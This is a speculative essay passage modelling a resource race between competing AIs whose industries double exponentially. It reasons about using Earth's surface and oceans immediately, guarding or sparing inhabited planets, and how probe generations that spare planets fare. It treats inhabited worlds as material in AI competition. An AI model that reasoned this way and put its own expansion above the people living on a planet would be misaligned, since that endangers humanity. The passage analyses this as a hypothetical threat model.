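A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every eight months, and they eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their industry. If one of them gets two days ahead, its industry will be larger than its rival's by a factor of

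2^(2/243) ≈ 1.006,

where 243 is the number of days in eight months. Its share rises from 50 percent to about 50.14 percent. If both had started two days later, they would together have lost only about a trillionth of what they could reach. The two days are therefore worth more than a billion times as much to one competitor as to the pair. If industry doubled every month, the same lead would be worth about 1.2 percent of everything.

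A race like this strengthens the case for using Earth's surface and oceans immediately, but most of the planet's rock would probably become available too late to affect the result. Once the race was over, the winner could decide what to do with that rock without pressure from a rival.

Rivals could also meet at another star. An AI that left an inhabited planet whole would be leaving material for its competitor, so it might have to guard the planet too. The two could agree to leave the planet alone, which would put neither at a disadvantage, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

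Over many generations of probes, AIs that spared planets might fall behind AIs that didn't. The effect would be weak if both could mine stars. An AI that spared one Earth around a star like the Sun would give up about three millionths of the system's matter. If each generation of probes grew more slowly by that proportion, the difference after a hundred generations would be only 0.03 percent. AIs that could mine only solid bodies might give up nearly half of their rock, but probes need so little material that even this would hardly slow their spread.
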